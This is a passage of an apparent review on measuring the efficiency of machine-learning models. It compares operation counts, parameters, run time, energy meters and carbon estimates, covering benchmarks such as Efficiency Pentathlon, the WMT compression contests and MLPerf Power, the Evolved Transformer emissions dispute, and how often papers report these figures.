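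Reducing operations does not always save time. One technique replaces a large matrix multiplication with several small ones and can remove 75% of a network's operations. The resulting network can still run slower than the original on a GPU, because the GPU's software runs single large multiplications most efficiently.

These differences affect comparisons between well-known models. Among the image classifiers that Dehghani and colleagues compared, the EfficientNet family offered some of the best trade-offs between accuracy and either parameter count or number of operations, but Swin Transformers led on speed. EfficientNet's designers used an automated search that optimised for the number of operations, which partly explains its lead on that measure.

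Researchers often match models on one measure to make a comparison fair, which can make it less fair on another. ByT5, a language model that reads text byte by byte, doesn't need the large table of word pieces that other models have, so its developers added layers to bring the parameter count back up. These layers require a lot of calculation, while the table would have required hardly any, so a "small" or "base" ByT5 is considerably slower than other models with the same label.

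Matching models on operations can also make a comparison unfair. The Perceiver IO paper compares its general-purpose network with a version of BERT shrunk to use the same number of operations. This BERT had 20 million parameters and 6 layers, while Perceiver IO had 425 million and 40. When no single match is fair, Dehghani and colleagues recommend showing several.

### Operations and measured energy

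Schwartz and colleagues proposed operation counts partly because they expected the counts to track energy use. Henderson and colleagues tested this with their energy tracker. They took pretrained image classifiers from nine families, including AlexNet, VGG, MobileNet and Wide ResNet, and ran each one 50,000 times on a single image. They recorded the electricity used, the time taken and the number of operations and parameters, and ran the whole experiment four times.

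They then calculated R², the share of the variation in one quantity explained by a straight-line relationship with another. It ranges from 0 (no straight-line relationship) to 1 (a perfect one).

| Predictor | R² with energy | R² with time |
|---|---|---|
| Operations, across all families | 0.083 | 0.005 |
| Parameters, across all families | 0.002 | 0.14 |
| Operations, within the VGG family | 0.999 | 0.998 |

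Across model families, operation counts accounted for only about 8% of the variation in energy and almost none in time, but within the VGG family they accounted for nearly all of the variation in both. The versions of VGG use the same types of operation in different amounts, so doubling the total count roughly doubles the number of each type.

Operation counts are a good guide when a researcher enlarges or shrinks one design, but a poor one when a paper claims that a new architecture is more efficient than an old one, which is when readers most need them.

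The value of 0.083 applies to this test and could be quite different in another. Nine families is a small sample, and running one image at a time probably weakened the relationship. A GPU can process many images at once, so a single small image leaves much of it idle, and the fixed overhead of starting each step makes up more of the total.

### Why operations and energy come apart

Much of the explanation is the energy needed to fetch data. The 6,000-fold ratio from Patterson and colleagues compares the 1,300 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) used by one access to main memory with the 0.21 used by one 16-bit operation. The energy a program uses therefore depends heavily on how many operations it performs with each number it fetches.

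Suppose a program does 100 operations for each memory access. The arithmetic takes 21 picojoules and the access takes 1,300, so removing half the operations would save less than 1% of the energy. If the program instead does 100,000 operations per access, the arithmetic takes 21,000 picojoules, and removing half the operations would save about 47%.

Different versions of VGG have similar ratios of arithmetic to memory access, which would explain why their energy use follows their operation counts so closely. MobileNet, designed to need few operations, relies on depthwise convolution, which applies each filter to only one channel of the image. The chip therefore does little arithmetic with each number it fetches from memory. Henderson and colleagues cite a measurement in which these convolutions made up 3% of a network's multiplications and additions but took 83% of its training time.

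Chip designers have found it much easier to speed up arithmetic than memory. Patterson and colleagues use this to help explain why machine learning accounted for 70% to 80% of floating-point operations at Google but only 10% to 15% of energy use. They advise researchers who want to save energy to prioritize reducing memory accesses over reducing operations.

### The ECOpt experiments

*Optimising for Energy Efficiency and Performance in Machine Learning* (Dos Santos Ferreira, Paleyes and Lawrence, 2026) describes ECOpt, a program that searches for model settings with both good performance and low energy use.

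They began with a simple network and increased its depth from 1 layer to 30. Parameters, operations, time and energy all rose linearly, as expected when every added layer is the same.

In their next test, on an image network, the parameter count failed to reflect a drop in operations, time and energy. The network slides small filters across the picture, and the researchers lengthened the filters' steps one pixel at a time, from two pixels to seven. Longer steps mean fewer positions to calculate, which reduced all three measures, but the number of parameters stayed constant because the filters themselves did not change.

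Their largest test used 200 model designs for classifying images in CIFAR-10, a standard dataset of small pictures. They calculated how strongly each measure correlated with the energy used to run the models, on a scale from −1 to 1.

| Measure | Correlation with energy | Implied R² |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | −0.12 | 0.01 |
| Operations | 0.26 | 0.07 |
| Running time | 0.79 | 0.62 |

The result for operations is close to the correlation of 0.29 that Henderson and colleagues found six years earlier with different models and hardware. But both studies used image networks that are small for a modern GPU, and Dos Santos Ferreira and colleagues suspect that the smaller designs did not fully use their GPU. Running time was the best of the three predictors, but it left more than a third of the variation unexplained.

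The evidence for using parameter count as a cost measure was stronger for language models. The researchers measured four, from GPT-2 (132 million parameters) to Llama 3.1 (8 billion), and found that tokens generated per joule fell as a power law of parameter count. Four models are too few to establish a law, but the result makes sense for Transformers that use every parameter on every token. It would not extend to mixture-of-experts models.

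The same model can also use very different amounts of energy depending on how someone runs it. The 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3 used about 14.3 joules per token when it processed one text at a time. ECOpt found that the best setting was 831 texts at a time, which cut this to 0.37 joules, a 38-fold improvement. The parameter count did not change, and the operations per token should have stayed about the same. With a large batch, the GPU can use each parameter it fetches for hundreds of texts, and less of the chip stands idle.

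Like the other measures, energy is not enough on its own. Two papers could report energy figures for Gemma 3 that differed 38-fold and both be right, so readers also need to know the batch size and the machine.

### Curves and frontiers

Dehghani and colleagues advise authors to report every cost measure available to them, plot the score against each one, and avoid highlighting the results on just one. They also advise authors to limit their claims to the setup they tested. They accept that a complete report is impossible, since nobody can time a model on every kind of hardware.

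They ask for curves because most methods come in several sizes, and the better method at one size may be worse at another. In their tests, widening the network worked better than deepening it when both used the same small number of operations, but worse when both used the same large number. Comparing a single pair of models would not have shown this.

When a plot contains many systems, the ones worth considering are those that no other system beats on both score and resource use. These systems form the Pareto frontier. The imaginary models A, B and C from the comparison of combined scores are all on the frontier. A fourth model that reached an accuracy of 0.88 and used 150 kWh would not be, because A is more accurate (0.90) and used less energy (100 kWh).

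A frontier rules out bad choices without fixing how much weight accuracy gets, which any combined score has to do. Readers still have to choose among A, B and C, but they can do so according to their needs.

Of the 200 designs in the CIFAR-10 search, seven were on the frontier. The most accurate classified 76.1% of pictures correctly and processed 20.1 pictures per joule. The most efficient classified 47.2% correctly and processed 22.8 per joule. Choosing the most efficient design over the most accurate would save 12% of the energy but lose 29 percentage points of accuracy, which few users would want. Dos Santos Ferreira and colleagues argue against merging the two measures because a single number can hide trade-offs like this one.

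Authors can easily overlook that a tiny difference can put a system on or off the frontier. If two systems use the same resources and one scores 0.1 points higher, the other is off the frontier, even if the difference is due to chance. Showing the uncertainty of each score on the plot would keep readers from mistaking a chance difference for a real one.

### Efficiency Pentathlon

Plots from different papers are hard to compare because each laboratory has its own hardware. Peng, Cao and colleagues (2023) tried to solve this in *Efficiency Pentathlon* by running everyone's models themselves. Researchers send in their code and trained model, and the organisers run one job at a time on a dedicated server with two Nvidia RTX 8000 GPUs.

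The name comes from the five measures that the platform reports:

- throughput, the number of inputs the system processes per second
- latency, the delay before a user gets an answer
- the peak memory in use
- energy, with an estimate of carbon
- the number of parameters

Throughput and latency both measure speed, but they can differ greatly. A system that takes one second to process 100 sentences together has a throughput of 100 sentences per second, yet each user waits a full second.

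Peng and colleagues test each model in four situations. In the first, the model receives batches of a fixed size, as in most research papers. In the second, the batch size varies at random, as it would for an online service. In the third, the model receives one input at a time, as it would in a phone assistant. In the fourth, it receives all the inputs at the start, so it can sort them by length to process them efficiently, as it might when translating a book.

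The organisers measure the whole server's electricity use with a meter on its power cables. In their tests the GPU never accounted for more than about a third of the power, even at full capacity. Earlier research had put its share at around 70% during training. A paper that used the training figure to convert GPU-hours to energy would therefore greatly underestimate the energy needed to run a model like these.

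Their first results, on German-to-English translation, show why they wanted several measures. WMT19-Meta has 314 million parameters, more than four times as many as OPUS, a rival model, and its translations had a much better BLEU score. It still matched OPUS on latency, memory and energy, and was clearly behind only on throughput. A reader who saw only the parameter counts would have expected OPUS to be far more efficient on every measure. Someone translating a large archive might choose OPUS, while someone building a live translation service would probably choose WMT19-Meta.

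Changing the number format had large effects that don't show up in a parameter count. Storing numbers in 16 bits instead of 32 at least halved the latency, memory use and energy use of the largest model, which had 4.7 billion parameters, but OPUS gained little except throughput.

### Translation contests

Machine-translation researchers have held efficiency contests for years, and these show how to report several measures in practice. *Neural Machine Translation Speed*, the organiser's account of the 2020 contest, states that no single system was best. Three teams submitted programs, which the organiser ran on a million English sentences using fixed cloud machines. Separate plots show translation quality against speed, file size and memory, each with its own Pareto frontier.

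The organiser also used rental prices to compare CPUs with GPUs, and found that GPUs were usually cheaper. The CPU machine cost $4.08 an hour and the GPU machine $0.526, so the CPU machine had to translate nearly eight times as fast to cost the same per word.

Some measures reflected choices that had little to do with the models. Memory use depended mostly on batch size, which teams set high to gain speed. Teams could also compress their files and unpack them before running, so a small file did not guarantee low memory use.

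The contests now involve much larger models. *Findings of the WMT 2025 Shared Task on Model Compression* (Gaido, Grundkiewicz and colleagues, 2025) describes the first edition of a contest to shrink general language models while keeping their translations good. The annual Conference on Machine Translation (WMT, 2026) held the second edition in Budapest in October 2026.

In *Findings of the WMT 2026 Shared Task on Model Compression*, Gowda, Gaido and colleagues (2026) ran every entry on one Nvidia H100 GPU. Most of the 13 teams compressed the same model, Google's 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3. The table gives some of the results. The quality scores are for Czech-to-German translation and come from an automatic judge that does not need a human translation to compare against.

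| System | Size (GiB) | Speed (characters per second) | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 22.74 | 735 | 56.3 |
| Organisers' 8-bit version | 12.34 | 393 | 56.4 |
| Organisers' 4-bit version | 7.78 | 800 | 55.5 |
| TahomaMT, 8-bit | 10.72 | 5,591 | 56.2 |
| TahomaMT, 4-bit | 6.02 | 4,890 | 54.9 |
| TahomaMT, 4-bit, best of four | 6.03 | 2,210 | 56.1 |
| Tiny Titans, factorised matrices | 11.75 | 17 | 31.5 |

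The organisers' 8-bit version was little more than half the size of the original, but only about half as fast. TahomaMT, a team from Microsoft, produced an 8-bit version of similar size that ran 14 times as fast. The team ran the model with its own software and used 8 bits for the calculations as well as the stored parameters. A paper that reported only file size would have made the two versions look almost equally efficient.

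The "best of four" entry produces four translations of each text and uses a second, small model to pick one. Quality rose by 1.2 points and file size barely changed, but translation took more than twice as long, which file size alone would not show.

Whether an entry appears to improve on the original model also depends on the quality score. Two entries from the Italian institute FBK beat the original on the score in the table but did worse than it on another automatic score. The contest reports size, memory and speed but not energy, so its results don't show which entry uses the least electricity.

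### MLPerf Power and energy leaderboards

Peng and colleagues write that MLPerf, a set of industry benchmarks, encourages better hardware, while their own platform, Efficiency Pentathlon, holds the hardware constant to encourage better algorithms. In MLPerf's training benchmark, entrants compete to train a given model to a given quality using the fewest resources. Dehghani and colleagues warn against generalizing the results beyond that task, because the winner might lose with another model or a slightly higher quality target.

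MLPerf Power extends the benchmarks to energy. Dos Santos Ferreira and colleagues, who follow several of its conventions, report that the systems it covers draw from 5.6 milliwatts for tiny sensors to at least 498 kilowatts for large clusters, a nearly hundred-million-fold range. The usual unit for running a model is samples per joule, excluding the energy used for cooling. MLPerf Power has also produced evidence that storing numbers less precisely can improve energy efficiency by up to 70% without loss of quality.

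Dos Santos Ferreira and colleagues point to the AI Energy Score from Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, as an example for developers of new models to follow. A public leaderboard like this can provide energy figures for models whose developers never published any. It needs access to the model, though, so it can't measure a closed one unless the developer cooperates.

Despite these efforts, energy figures were still not common when the ECOpt paper appeared in April 2026. ECOpt reports that its seven simple designs advanced the state of the art on CIFAR-10 for accuracy and energy together. This was not the paper's aim, and it attributes the result largely to how few energy figures other researchers had published.

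### Choosing the flattering number

If authors can choose among many cost measures, they can report the one on which their model does best. Dehghani and colleagues consider this a problem with current practice, in which authors report one or two measures they choose, perhaps without realising that others would make their model look worse. A fixed list would make selective reporting harder, because a missing figure would be obvious. Contest organisers go further by taking the measurements themselves and publishing all of them.

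Even with a fixed list of measures, authors can emphasise their best result, and a longer list gives them more results to choose from. Suppose 20 systems are ranked randomly and independently on each measure. With accuracy and one cost measure, an average of 3.6 systems would be on the Pareto frontier. With accuracy and five cost measures, the average would be 16.5, and most authors could truthfully claim that no rival was better on every measure. Real cost measures are partly related, so the number would be lower, but being on the frontier would still mean much less with six measures than with two.

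The CIFAR-10 result shows that a place on the frontier can mean little even with two measures. The previous leader, SAFormer, is 95.8% accurate and has a theoretical energy use of 0.49 millijoules per picture. The best ECOpt design is only 76.1% accurate, but it is also on the frontier because its theoretical energy use is lower, at 0.39 millijoules. Both energy figures come from counting operations and assuming a fixed energy for each. On the researchers' own machine, the ECOpt design used about 50 millijoules per picture, over a hundred times the theoretical figure, so the comparison doesn't show which network would use less electricity in practice.

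Separate plots of score against each measure are useful, as in the translation contests, because different users care about different measures. Authors can also state the model's intended use before the results. If it is meant for phones, energy and memory matter most, and higher throughput is irrelevant.

Reporting more measures does not solve the problem of an unfair baseline. Authors sometimes claim that a new method does almost as well as an old one with much less training. Dehghani and colleagues object that nobody may have tried to reduce the training the old method needs. Lowering the learning rate earlier, for example, can bring a model to a good score quickly, though its final score is lower. With that change, the old method might beat the new one even with less training.

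### Designs that suit the test machine

Running every model on the same machine makes measurements comparable, but it favours designs that happen to suit that machine. Google's TPU chips, for example, round the number of inputs up to a multiple of 128. A Vision Transformer that divides a picture into 256 patches needs no rounding. If the design adds one input to summarise the picture, as many do, the chip rounds 257 inputs up to 384, an increase of 50% over the original 256 that might not occur on another chip.

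Dos Santos Ferreira and colleagues measured their four language models on five machines and found that the machines' ranking depended on the model. When processing one text at a time, a laptop without a separate GPU generated more tokens per joule than the GPU machines on the three smaller models and fell behind only on the largest. After ECOpt chose a better batch size for Gemma 3, a GPU server overtook the laptop.

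They still concluded that energy figures are worth publishing, because energy use varied about twice as much between models as between machines. That supports using the figures to choose between a small model and a large one. But their largest model had 60 times as many parameters as their smallest, and papers usually compare models of similar size. Energy use could easily vary less between those models than between machines.

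Testing on more than one kind of hardware is the most direct way to keep results from depending on a single machine. The 2020 translation contest used both processors and GPUs, and Peng and colleagues planned to add a small computer of the kind found in cars, and later a phone. The strongest reason to report operation counts as well, despite their weak link with energy, is that the test machine doesn't affect them.

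The choice of machine can also influence later research. Dehghani and colleagues point out that methods which seem to train faster attract more users, who then improve them further. A design that suits today's chips can therefore attract more work, while one that might have been better with the same effort gets little attention.

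## How accurately energy and carbon can be measured

Most energy and carbon figures in papers come from software running on the authors' machine or from a calculation, and readers can rarely check either. A carbon figure is the product of power, running time, PUE and carbon intensity. If any one of these is 30% too high, the result is too, unless errors in the others offset it.

### What software meters read and miss

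In *How to estimate carbon footprint when training deep learning models?*, Bouza Heguerte, Bugeau and Lannelongue (2023) compared seven tools. Four of them, including CodeCarbon and experiment-impact-tracker, read the power sensors in Nvidia's GPUs every 10 or 15 seconds. The other three look up a chip's thermal design power (TDP), roughly the most it draws under sustained load, and multiply it by the running time. None of the seven measures the power supply or the fans.

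The user's permissions can also affect what a tool covers. Reading the sensors in Intel's processors usually requires administrator rights, which many users of shared servers lack. Without these rights, CodeCarbon falls back on the processor's thermal design power (TDP) and assumes that the processor is half used. CarbonTracker leaves out the processor and memory, and experiment-impact-tracker doesn't run at all. Two papers that name the same tool could therefore report figures that aren't comparable.

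Tools for estimating energy use can disagree widely. Bouza Heguerte and colleagues trained a small classifier of handwritten digits for 57 seconds on a server with eight GPUs. The tools' estimates, excluding data-centre overhead, ranged from 1.6 to 38 watt-hours. The highest estimate implies an average power of 2,400 watts, more than the rated power of all eight GPUs together, although the job used only one. A one-minute job on a mostly idle machine is an extreme case, because the tools treat idle hardware differently.

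A better test is to compare the software with a meter at the wall socket. *Ground-Truthing AI Energy Consumption* (Fischer, 2025) did this for CodeCarbon and for the method behind the ML Emissions Calculator, a website that multiplies a fixed power by the running time. Fischer plugged a workstation with one Nvidia GPU into a cheap energy meter and used a camera and software to read its display before and after each run. The tests covered 50 trained models with 2 million to 23 billion parameters, and Fischer averaged three runs of each test. Thirty models classified images for two minutes, and the other twenty were language models that answered prompts for fifteen minutes.

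CodeCarbon's readings were consistently 20% to 30% too low, because software cannot measure the energy used by the power supply, cooling or peripheral devices. The fixed-power estimates ranged from 40% too low to 40% too high, because they assumed a constant 300 watts. This was too much for the small models and too little for the large ones, which drew up to 534 watts.

A consistent error is easy to correct. On a machine like Fischer's, multiplying CodeCarbon's reading by 1.25 to 1.43 would give roughly the true figure, and Fischer suggests building such a factor into the tools. But the study used only one machine, and the right factor probably varies. When the image classifiers ran on the CPU instead of the GPU, the error in watt-seconds was more than ten times as large for nearly every configuration. Part of that increase is probably because a CPU uses more energy to process the same images,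 so the percentage error will have grown by less.

Rodriguez, Degioanni and colleagues (2024) judged CodeCarbon more favourably in *Evaluating the Energy Consumption of Machine Learning*. They compared several software estimates with a smart plug's readings while training three image classifiers and adapting a BERT language model on a desktop computer. CodeCarbon and CarbonTracker came close to the plug's figure.

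The two studies used different definitions of the true figure. Rodriguez and colleagues first subtracted the computer's idle power, which was 66 watts at the socket. Suppose a job raises a computer's power draw from 66 watts to 400, and the software reports 300. The reading is 25% too low if the whole 400 watts counts, but only 10% too low if just the extra 334 watts count. Authors therefore need to state whether their figure includes idle power.

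The sensors add smaller errors. Henderson and colleagues cite Nvidia's documentation, which lists its GPU power readings as accurate to within 5 watts. They also warn that a tool may take readings at unrepresentative moments, especially in short jobs, which is one reason they advise repeating each run.

### Shared machines

A wall meter measures the energy used by a whole machine, and the GPU readings in most of these tools cover everything running on the GPU. On a shared server, someone therefore has to divide the total among the jobs.

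Experiment-impact-tracker divides a machine's total energy use among its jobs according to each job's share of the activity, so a job's figure depends on what else is running. Suppose a processor draws 60 watts when idle and 40 more for each job. A job running alone is assigned all 100 watts. If a second, identical job runs beside it, each is assigned half of 140 watts, or 70. The two figures add up to what the machine used, so they are suitable for calculating a total, but the same job appears to use 30% less power on the busy machine.

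Users who book only part of a server often cannot accurately measure the energy their own job uses. On Grid5000, a French research cluster, Bouza Heguerte and colleagues could not get administrator rights without booking a whole server, and the server's wattmeter measured the combined power of every job running on it.

### Assumed utilisation

Authors who did not measure power have to assume how heavily the chips were used. Green Algorithms, an online calculator, assumes full utilisation unless the user enters another figure. In tests by Rodriguez and colleagues, this default gave estimates higher than the computer's total consumption at the socket. When they entered the utilisation they had measured, the calculator was about as accurate as the tools that read sensors.

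A chip's thermal design power (TDP) can be higher or lower than the power it draws in use. According to *Carbon Emissions and Large Neural Network Training*, Google's TPU v3 chips drew 245 to 310 watts each when training large language models, including their share of the host computer, which is below their TDP of 450 watts. Nvidia's V100 chips drew 330 watts each when training GPT-3, above their TDP of 300 watts.

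Estimating a chip's power from its speed is also a mistake. During GPT-3's training, the V100s ran at about 20% of their peak speed but still drew full power. Multiplying the V100's TDP by the 33% utilisation that OpenAI assumed in 2018 gives 100 watts, less than a third of the measured figure.

Henderson and colleagues tested several such shortcuts on one of their own experiments, in which the PPO algorithm learned to play Pong. They compared their tracker's energy figure with three kinds of estimate:

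- running time × number of GPUs × TDP, at either one-third or full utilisation
- measured GPU-hours × TDP
- the number of operations, converted to energy using the GPU's peak speed and TDP

The estimates differed significantly from the tracked figure, partly because they covered only the GPU and not the processor or memory. But the comparison cannot show exactly how wrong each estimate was, because the tracker relies on the same kind of sensors as CodeCarbon and may also have read too low.

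Patterson's group checked two online calculators against carbon figures based on measured power for large models. The ML Emissions Calculator's estimates were 0.53 to 1.64 times the group's figures, and Green Algorithms' estimates were 0.91 to 2.42 times. Both calculators use the type of chip, the running time and the approximate location, so estimates can be off by about a factor of two even when an author discloses all three.

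### Data-centre overhead and the grid

If users don't know their PUE or carbon intensity, most tools supply a default. Bouza Heguerte and colleagues list the defaults in use in 2023. The last column multiplies these defaults to give the carbon each tool would report for one kilowatt-hour used by the computer.

| Tool | Default PUE | Default carbon intensity (g/kWh) | Reported carbon (g) |
|---|---|---|---|
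| Green Algorithms | 1.67 | 475 | 793 |
| CarbonTracker | 1.55 | 475 | 736 |
| Experiment-impact-tracker | 1.58 | 301 | 476 |
| CodeCarbon | None, except for cloud providers | 475 | 475 |
| Cumulator | None | 447 | 447 |
| Eco2AI | 1 | 436.5 | 437 |

The defaults alone can make one tool's carbon figure 1.8 times another's for the same electricity.

A wrong PUE can also offset another error and hide it. Suppose a tracker reads 25% too low, and its user applies the default PUE of 1.58 when the data centre's true value is 1.1. The result is only 8% too high, but correcting only one of the two errors would make it much less accurate.

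Carbon intensity changes from day to day with the weather and demand. In France it averaged 64 g/kWh on 5 March 2023 and 137 g/kWh on 29 March. Between those dates it rose from 432 to 786 g/kWh in South Carolina but barely changed in northern Sweden. Most tools use an average from an earlier year. Of the seven tools, only CarbonTracker and experiment-impact-tracker could fetch live figures, and only for Denmark, Great Britain and California.

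In the Pong experiment, Henderson and colleagues found that estimates based on the US average overstated emissions compared with live Californian data, while those based on California's average understated them. An annual average should work well enough for a project that runs at all hours for months, but it could be wrong by a factor of two for a single overnight job.

### The Evolved Transformer dispute

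The best-known error in this literature is Strubell and colleagues' estimate for Google's Evolved Transformer search, 284 tonnes against the 3.2 that Google later calculated. *Carbon Emissions and Large Neural Network Training* reconstructs the original calculation:

8 GPUs × 979 million training steps × 0.00028 hours per step × 0.2855 pounds per GPU-hour = about 626,000 pounds (284 tonnes)

The number of steps came from Google's paper and was correct. The number of GPUs and the time per step were those for training the large version of the Transformer. The table compares each input with what Google actually used.

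| Input | Strubell and colleagues | Google's account | Effect on the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Batch size (tokens per step) | 32,768 | 4,096 | 8 times too high |
| Network trained in the search | Large Transformer | Base Transformer | 2.3 times |
| Chips | Nvidia P100, 189 watts | Google TPU v2, 208 watts but 3.6 times as fast | 3.3 times |
| PUE | 1.58 | 1.10 | 1.4 times |
| Carbon intensity | US average | Google's Georgia data centre | Almost none |

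The first two rows multiply to 18.7 and the others to nearly 5, which gives the 88-fold gap.

Only the factor of 18.7 was a mistake. Strubell and colleagues had estimated the search's emissions on ordinary GPUs in an average American data centre, and the remaining factor reflects how much Google's equipment differed from that average.

Another input, the power used per GPU, was probably too low. Strubell and colleagues used 189 watts, based on software readings of the GPU, processor and memory. Google measured an average of 271 watts for the same model of GPU, counting everything in the rack, and suggested that the software might have taken readings too rarely. At 271 watts, the corrected estimate for an average data centre would rise from 15.2 tonnes to about 22, and the original estimate would be about 13 times too high instead of 18.7.

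Other researchers then made the error much larger. According to Patterson and colleagues, more than 1,000 papers cited the 2019 study for the carbon emissions of machine learning, and some mistook the figure for the search for that of training one model. A search is done once for a type of problem, and anyone can then train the resulting design without repeating it. By that mistaken reading, training the Evolved Transformer took more than 2 million GPU-hours, cost millions of dollars and emitted 284 tonnes. Training its medium-sized version actually took 120 hours of TPU time, cost about $40 and emitted 2.4 kg.

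The original estimate for the search was 88 times too high, and the search emitted about 1,350 times as much as one training run, so the papers' figure for one training run was about 120,000 times too high.

Patterson and colleagues write that estimates for papers that omitted their emissions "have been off 100x-100,000x". Their examples for both ends of the range come from this one search. The lower end is the error in the original estimate, rounded up from a factor of 88, and the upper end comes from the later confusion between searching and training. The range is therefore a poor guide to how accurate outside estimates usually are, and the calculators they tested were wrong by much less.

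Patterson and colleagues also had Google's internal records. They called the original error understandable because nobody outside the company could consult those records. The case is good evidence for their recommendation that authors publish energy and carbon figures themselves, since one line in Google's paper would have prevented both errors.

### Estimates for closed models

Researchers now often use closed models, whose power draw they cannot measure. In the automated review by McGinness and colleagues, about 40% of the papers at NeurIPS 2025, a leading machine-learning conference, used language models. Of all the papers, 24% used only open models, so about 16% used at least one closed model.

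McGinness and colleagues estimate the computation as

FLOPs = 2 × active parameters × tokens.

Researchers can find the number of tokens on their bill, but developers of closed models rarely disclose the number of active parameters. The guess of 50 billion comes from the open model DeepSeek-V4-Pro. For the OpenAI engineer's 210 billion tokens, the full calculation is

2 × 50 billion × 210 billion = 2.1 × 10²² FLOPs

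2.1 × 10²² FLOPs ÷ 6.77 × 10¹⁸ FLOPs per kWh = about 3,100 kWh

3,100 kWh × 0.384 kg/kWh = about 1,190 kg of carbon dioxide.

The result is proportional to the guess, and models with similar scores can have very different sizes. The table shows the results for other guesses.

| Active parameters | Basis for the guess | Energy | Carbon dioxide |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27 billion | Gemma 3 27B, a small open model | 1,700 kWh | 640 kg |
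| 50 billion | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 3,100 kWh | 1,190 kg |
| 100 billion | Epoch AI's assumption for OpenAI's GPT-4o | 6,200 kWh | 2,380 kg |
| 175 billion | GPT-3, which uses every parameter | 10,900 kWh | 4,170 kg |

The highest result is 6.5 times the lowest, but converting operations to energy may cause a larger error. McGinness and colleagues cite experiments in which the operation count was within 10% of the true number. They take their energy rate, about 1.9 trillion operations per joule, from Nvidia's published specifications. At that rate, the 4-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3 would need about 0.004 joules per token. Dos Santos Ferreira and colleagues measured 0.37 joules, nearly 90 times as much, even at the most efficient batch size.

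A large company probably runs its models more efficiently than that, so the gap for commercial models may be smaller. Even so, 1,190 kg is more likely too low than too high, unless the real model has far fewer active parameters than the guess.

### What developers have disclosed

Developers can measure energy use that outsiders have to guess, and several developers published figures in 2025. The most detailed account is Google's *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale* (Elsworth, Huang and colleagues, 2025). It reports that the median text prompt to the Gemini assistant used 0.24 watt-hours, based on the recorded power draw of the machines that run the assistant.

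Google's figure of 0.24 watt-hours per prompt covers the AI chips, the host computers' processors and memory, machines kept idle in case demand rises, and data-centre overhead. It leaves out networks, users' own devices and the training of the model. Under a narrower definition, closer to earlier studies that mainly counted the active AI chips, the figure for the same prompt is 0.10 watt-hours. The choice of what to include changed the result 2.4-fold, even though both figures come from Google's own measurements.

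At the rate that McGinness and colleagues use, 0.24 watt-hours would be enough for about 16,000 tokens from a model with 50 billion active parameters. The median chatbot exchange is probably far shorter, which is another sign that their rate is too low.

Other developers' figures are hard to compare with Google's. Elsworth and colleagues cite a June 2025 blog post in which Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, put the average ChatGPT prompt at 0.34 watt-hours without explaining what this included. They also cite a life-cycle assessment by the French developer Mistral, which reported 1.14 g of CO2-equivalent for a 400-token reply. Google's figure is a median, Altman's is an average and Mistral's is emissions for a reply of fixed length, so they do not show which service uses the least energy.

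Some outside estimates came close to the developers' figures. Epoch AI calculated about 0.3 watt-hours for a typical ChatGPT prompt, near Altman's number. But the EcoLogits calculator gave 1.83 to 6.95 watt-hours for a reply of only 50 tokens. Secrecy doesn't explain all the disagreement, since two ways of measuring Llama 3.1 70B, an open model, gave about 0.28 and 1.7 watt-hours per prompt.

These figures also go out of date quickly. Elsworth and colleagues report that the energy used by Gemini's median prompt fell 33-fold in a year, which implies that it used about 8 watt-hours a year earlier. A year-old figure would therefore have been wrong by more than the whole range in the table of parameter guesses. Carbon emissions per prompt fell 44-fold, partly because Google counts the clean energy it buys when calculating emissions.

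A per-prompt figure is useful to researchers only if their prompts resemble the ones used to calculate it. Someone who asks a model to read thousands of scientific papers sends much longer prompts than most chatbot users, so a per-token figure, with separate rates for input and output, would be more useful.

### How much precision is enough

To rank two models by energy use, authors need measurement errors that are similar for both. In Fischer's tests, CodeCarbon's readings were 70% to 80% of the true figures. At worst, it could report 80% of the true figure for one model and 70% for another, and it would still rank them correctly if the second used at least 1.15 times as much energy as the first. Authors can calculate the smallest safe gap for other measurement methods in the same way, using the errors found in each test.

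| Method | Estimate ÷ reference figure | Smallest safe gap |
|---|---|---|
| CodeCarbon, on one machine | 0.7 to 0.8 | 1.15-fold |
| Fixed power × time, on one machine | 0.6 to 1.4 | 2.4-fold |
| Green Algorithms, across sites | 0.91 to 2.42 | 2.7-fold |
| ML Emissions Calculator, across sites | 0.53 to 1.64 | 3.1-fold |

Any of these methods would therefore clearly show a tenfold saving, but a paper that claims a 10% saving needs better evidence than they can guarantee, such as repeated runs with a wall meter. For closed models, size and hardware are so uncertain that estimates can hardly be used to rank two rivals.

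Emissions estimates can be more accurate when added up across many papers, because errors in different directions partly cancel out. The ML Emissions Calculator was wrong by up to a factor of two on single models, but its typical estimate in tests by Patterson's group was 0.92 times the reference figure. Adding up estimates does not remove a consistent bias, however. Green Algorithms' typical estimate was 1.48 times the reference figure, so a total based on it could be about 50% too high.

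Calculating total energy use also requires the average energy per prompt, which can be far from the median. If nine prompts use 0.24 watt-hours each and the tenth uses 10, the median is 0.24 watt-hours but the average is about 1.2. Multiplying Google's median by the number of prompts could therefore greatly understate the energy that Gemini uses.

Accuracy matters most for the largest projects. If a thousand papers each emitted 10 kg, a 30% error in every figure would add up to 3 tonnes. A 1% error in Meta's location-based emissions figure for pretraining the Llama 4 models would be 20 tonnes.

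## How often papers report compute, energy and carbon

Since 2019, several groups of researchers have counted how many machine-learning papers and model releases report compute, energy or carbon. In every count of papers, few reported energy or carbon. Hardware details have become much more common, at least in research on language processing. The groups defined reporting differently, so each percentage below comes with its definition.

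### Early counts

In 2019, Schwartz and colleagues sampled 60 papers from ACL, NeurIPS and CVPR, leading conferences on language processing, machine learning and computer vision. They recorded whether each paper presented its main contribution as an improvement in accuracy, efficiency, both or neither, but not whether it reported figures such as training time. Accuracy was an aim in 90% of the ACL papers, 80% of the NeurIPS papers and 75% of the CVPR papers. Efficiency was an aim in 10%, 55% and 20%, respectively. The NeurIPS efficiency figure is high because many papers there prove how quickly a method learns from examples, which counted as efficiency.

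Henderson and colleagues counted reporting itself in 100 randomly chosen papers from NeurIPS 2019. They searched each paper for terms such as "nvidia", "hours", "flop", "joule" and "co2", and read the surrounding text to see what it referred to. They also looked through the papers for figures that the search had missed. They found that:

- 46 papers named the hardware
- 45 gave a running time
- 17 gave a measure of computation, such as operations, parameters or GPU-hours
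- 1 measured energy
- none gave a carbon figure

These rules were mostly generous. A paper counted even if it gave the figure for only some of its experiments, and the researchers replaced any paper that had no experiments. The rule on computation was stricter, because a description of the network did not count even though a reader can often calculate the operations from one. The sample was also small, at 100 papers, so the true share of papers naming their hardware could have been from about 36% to 56%. None of the 100 gave a carbon figure, but the true share that did could have been up to 3%.

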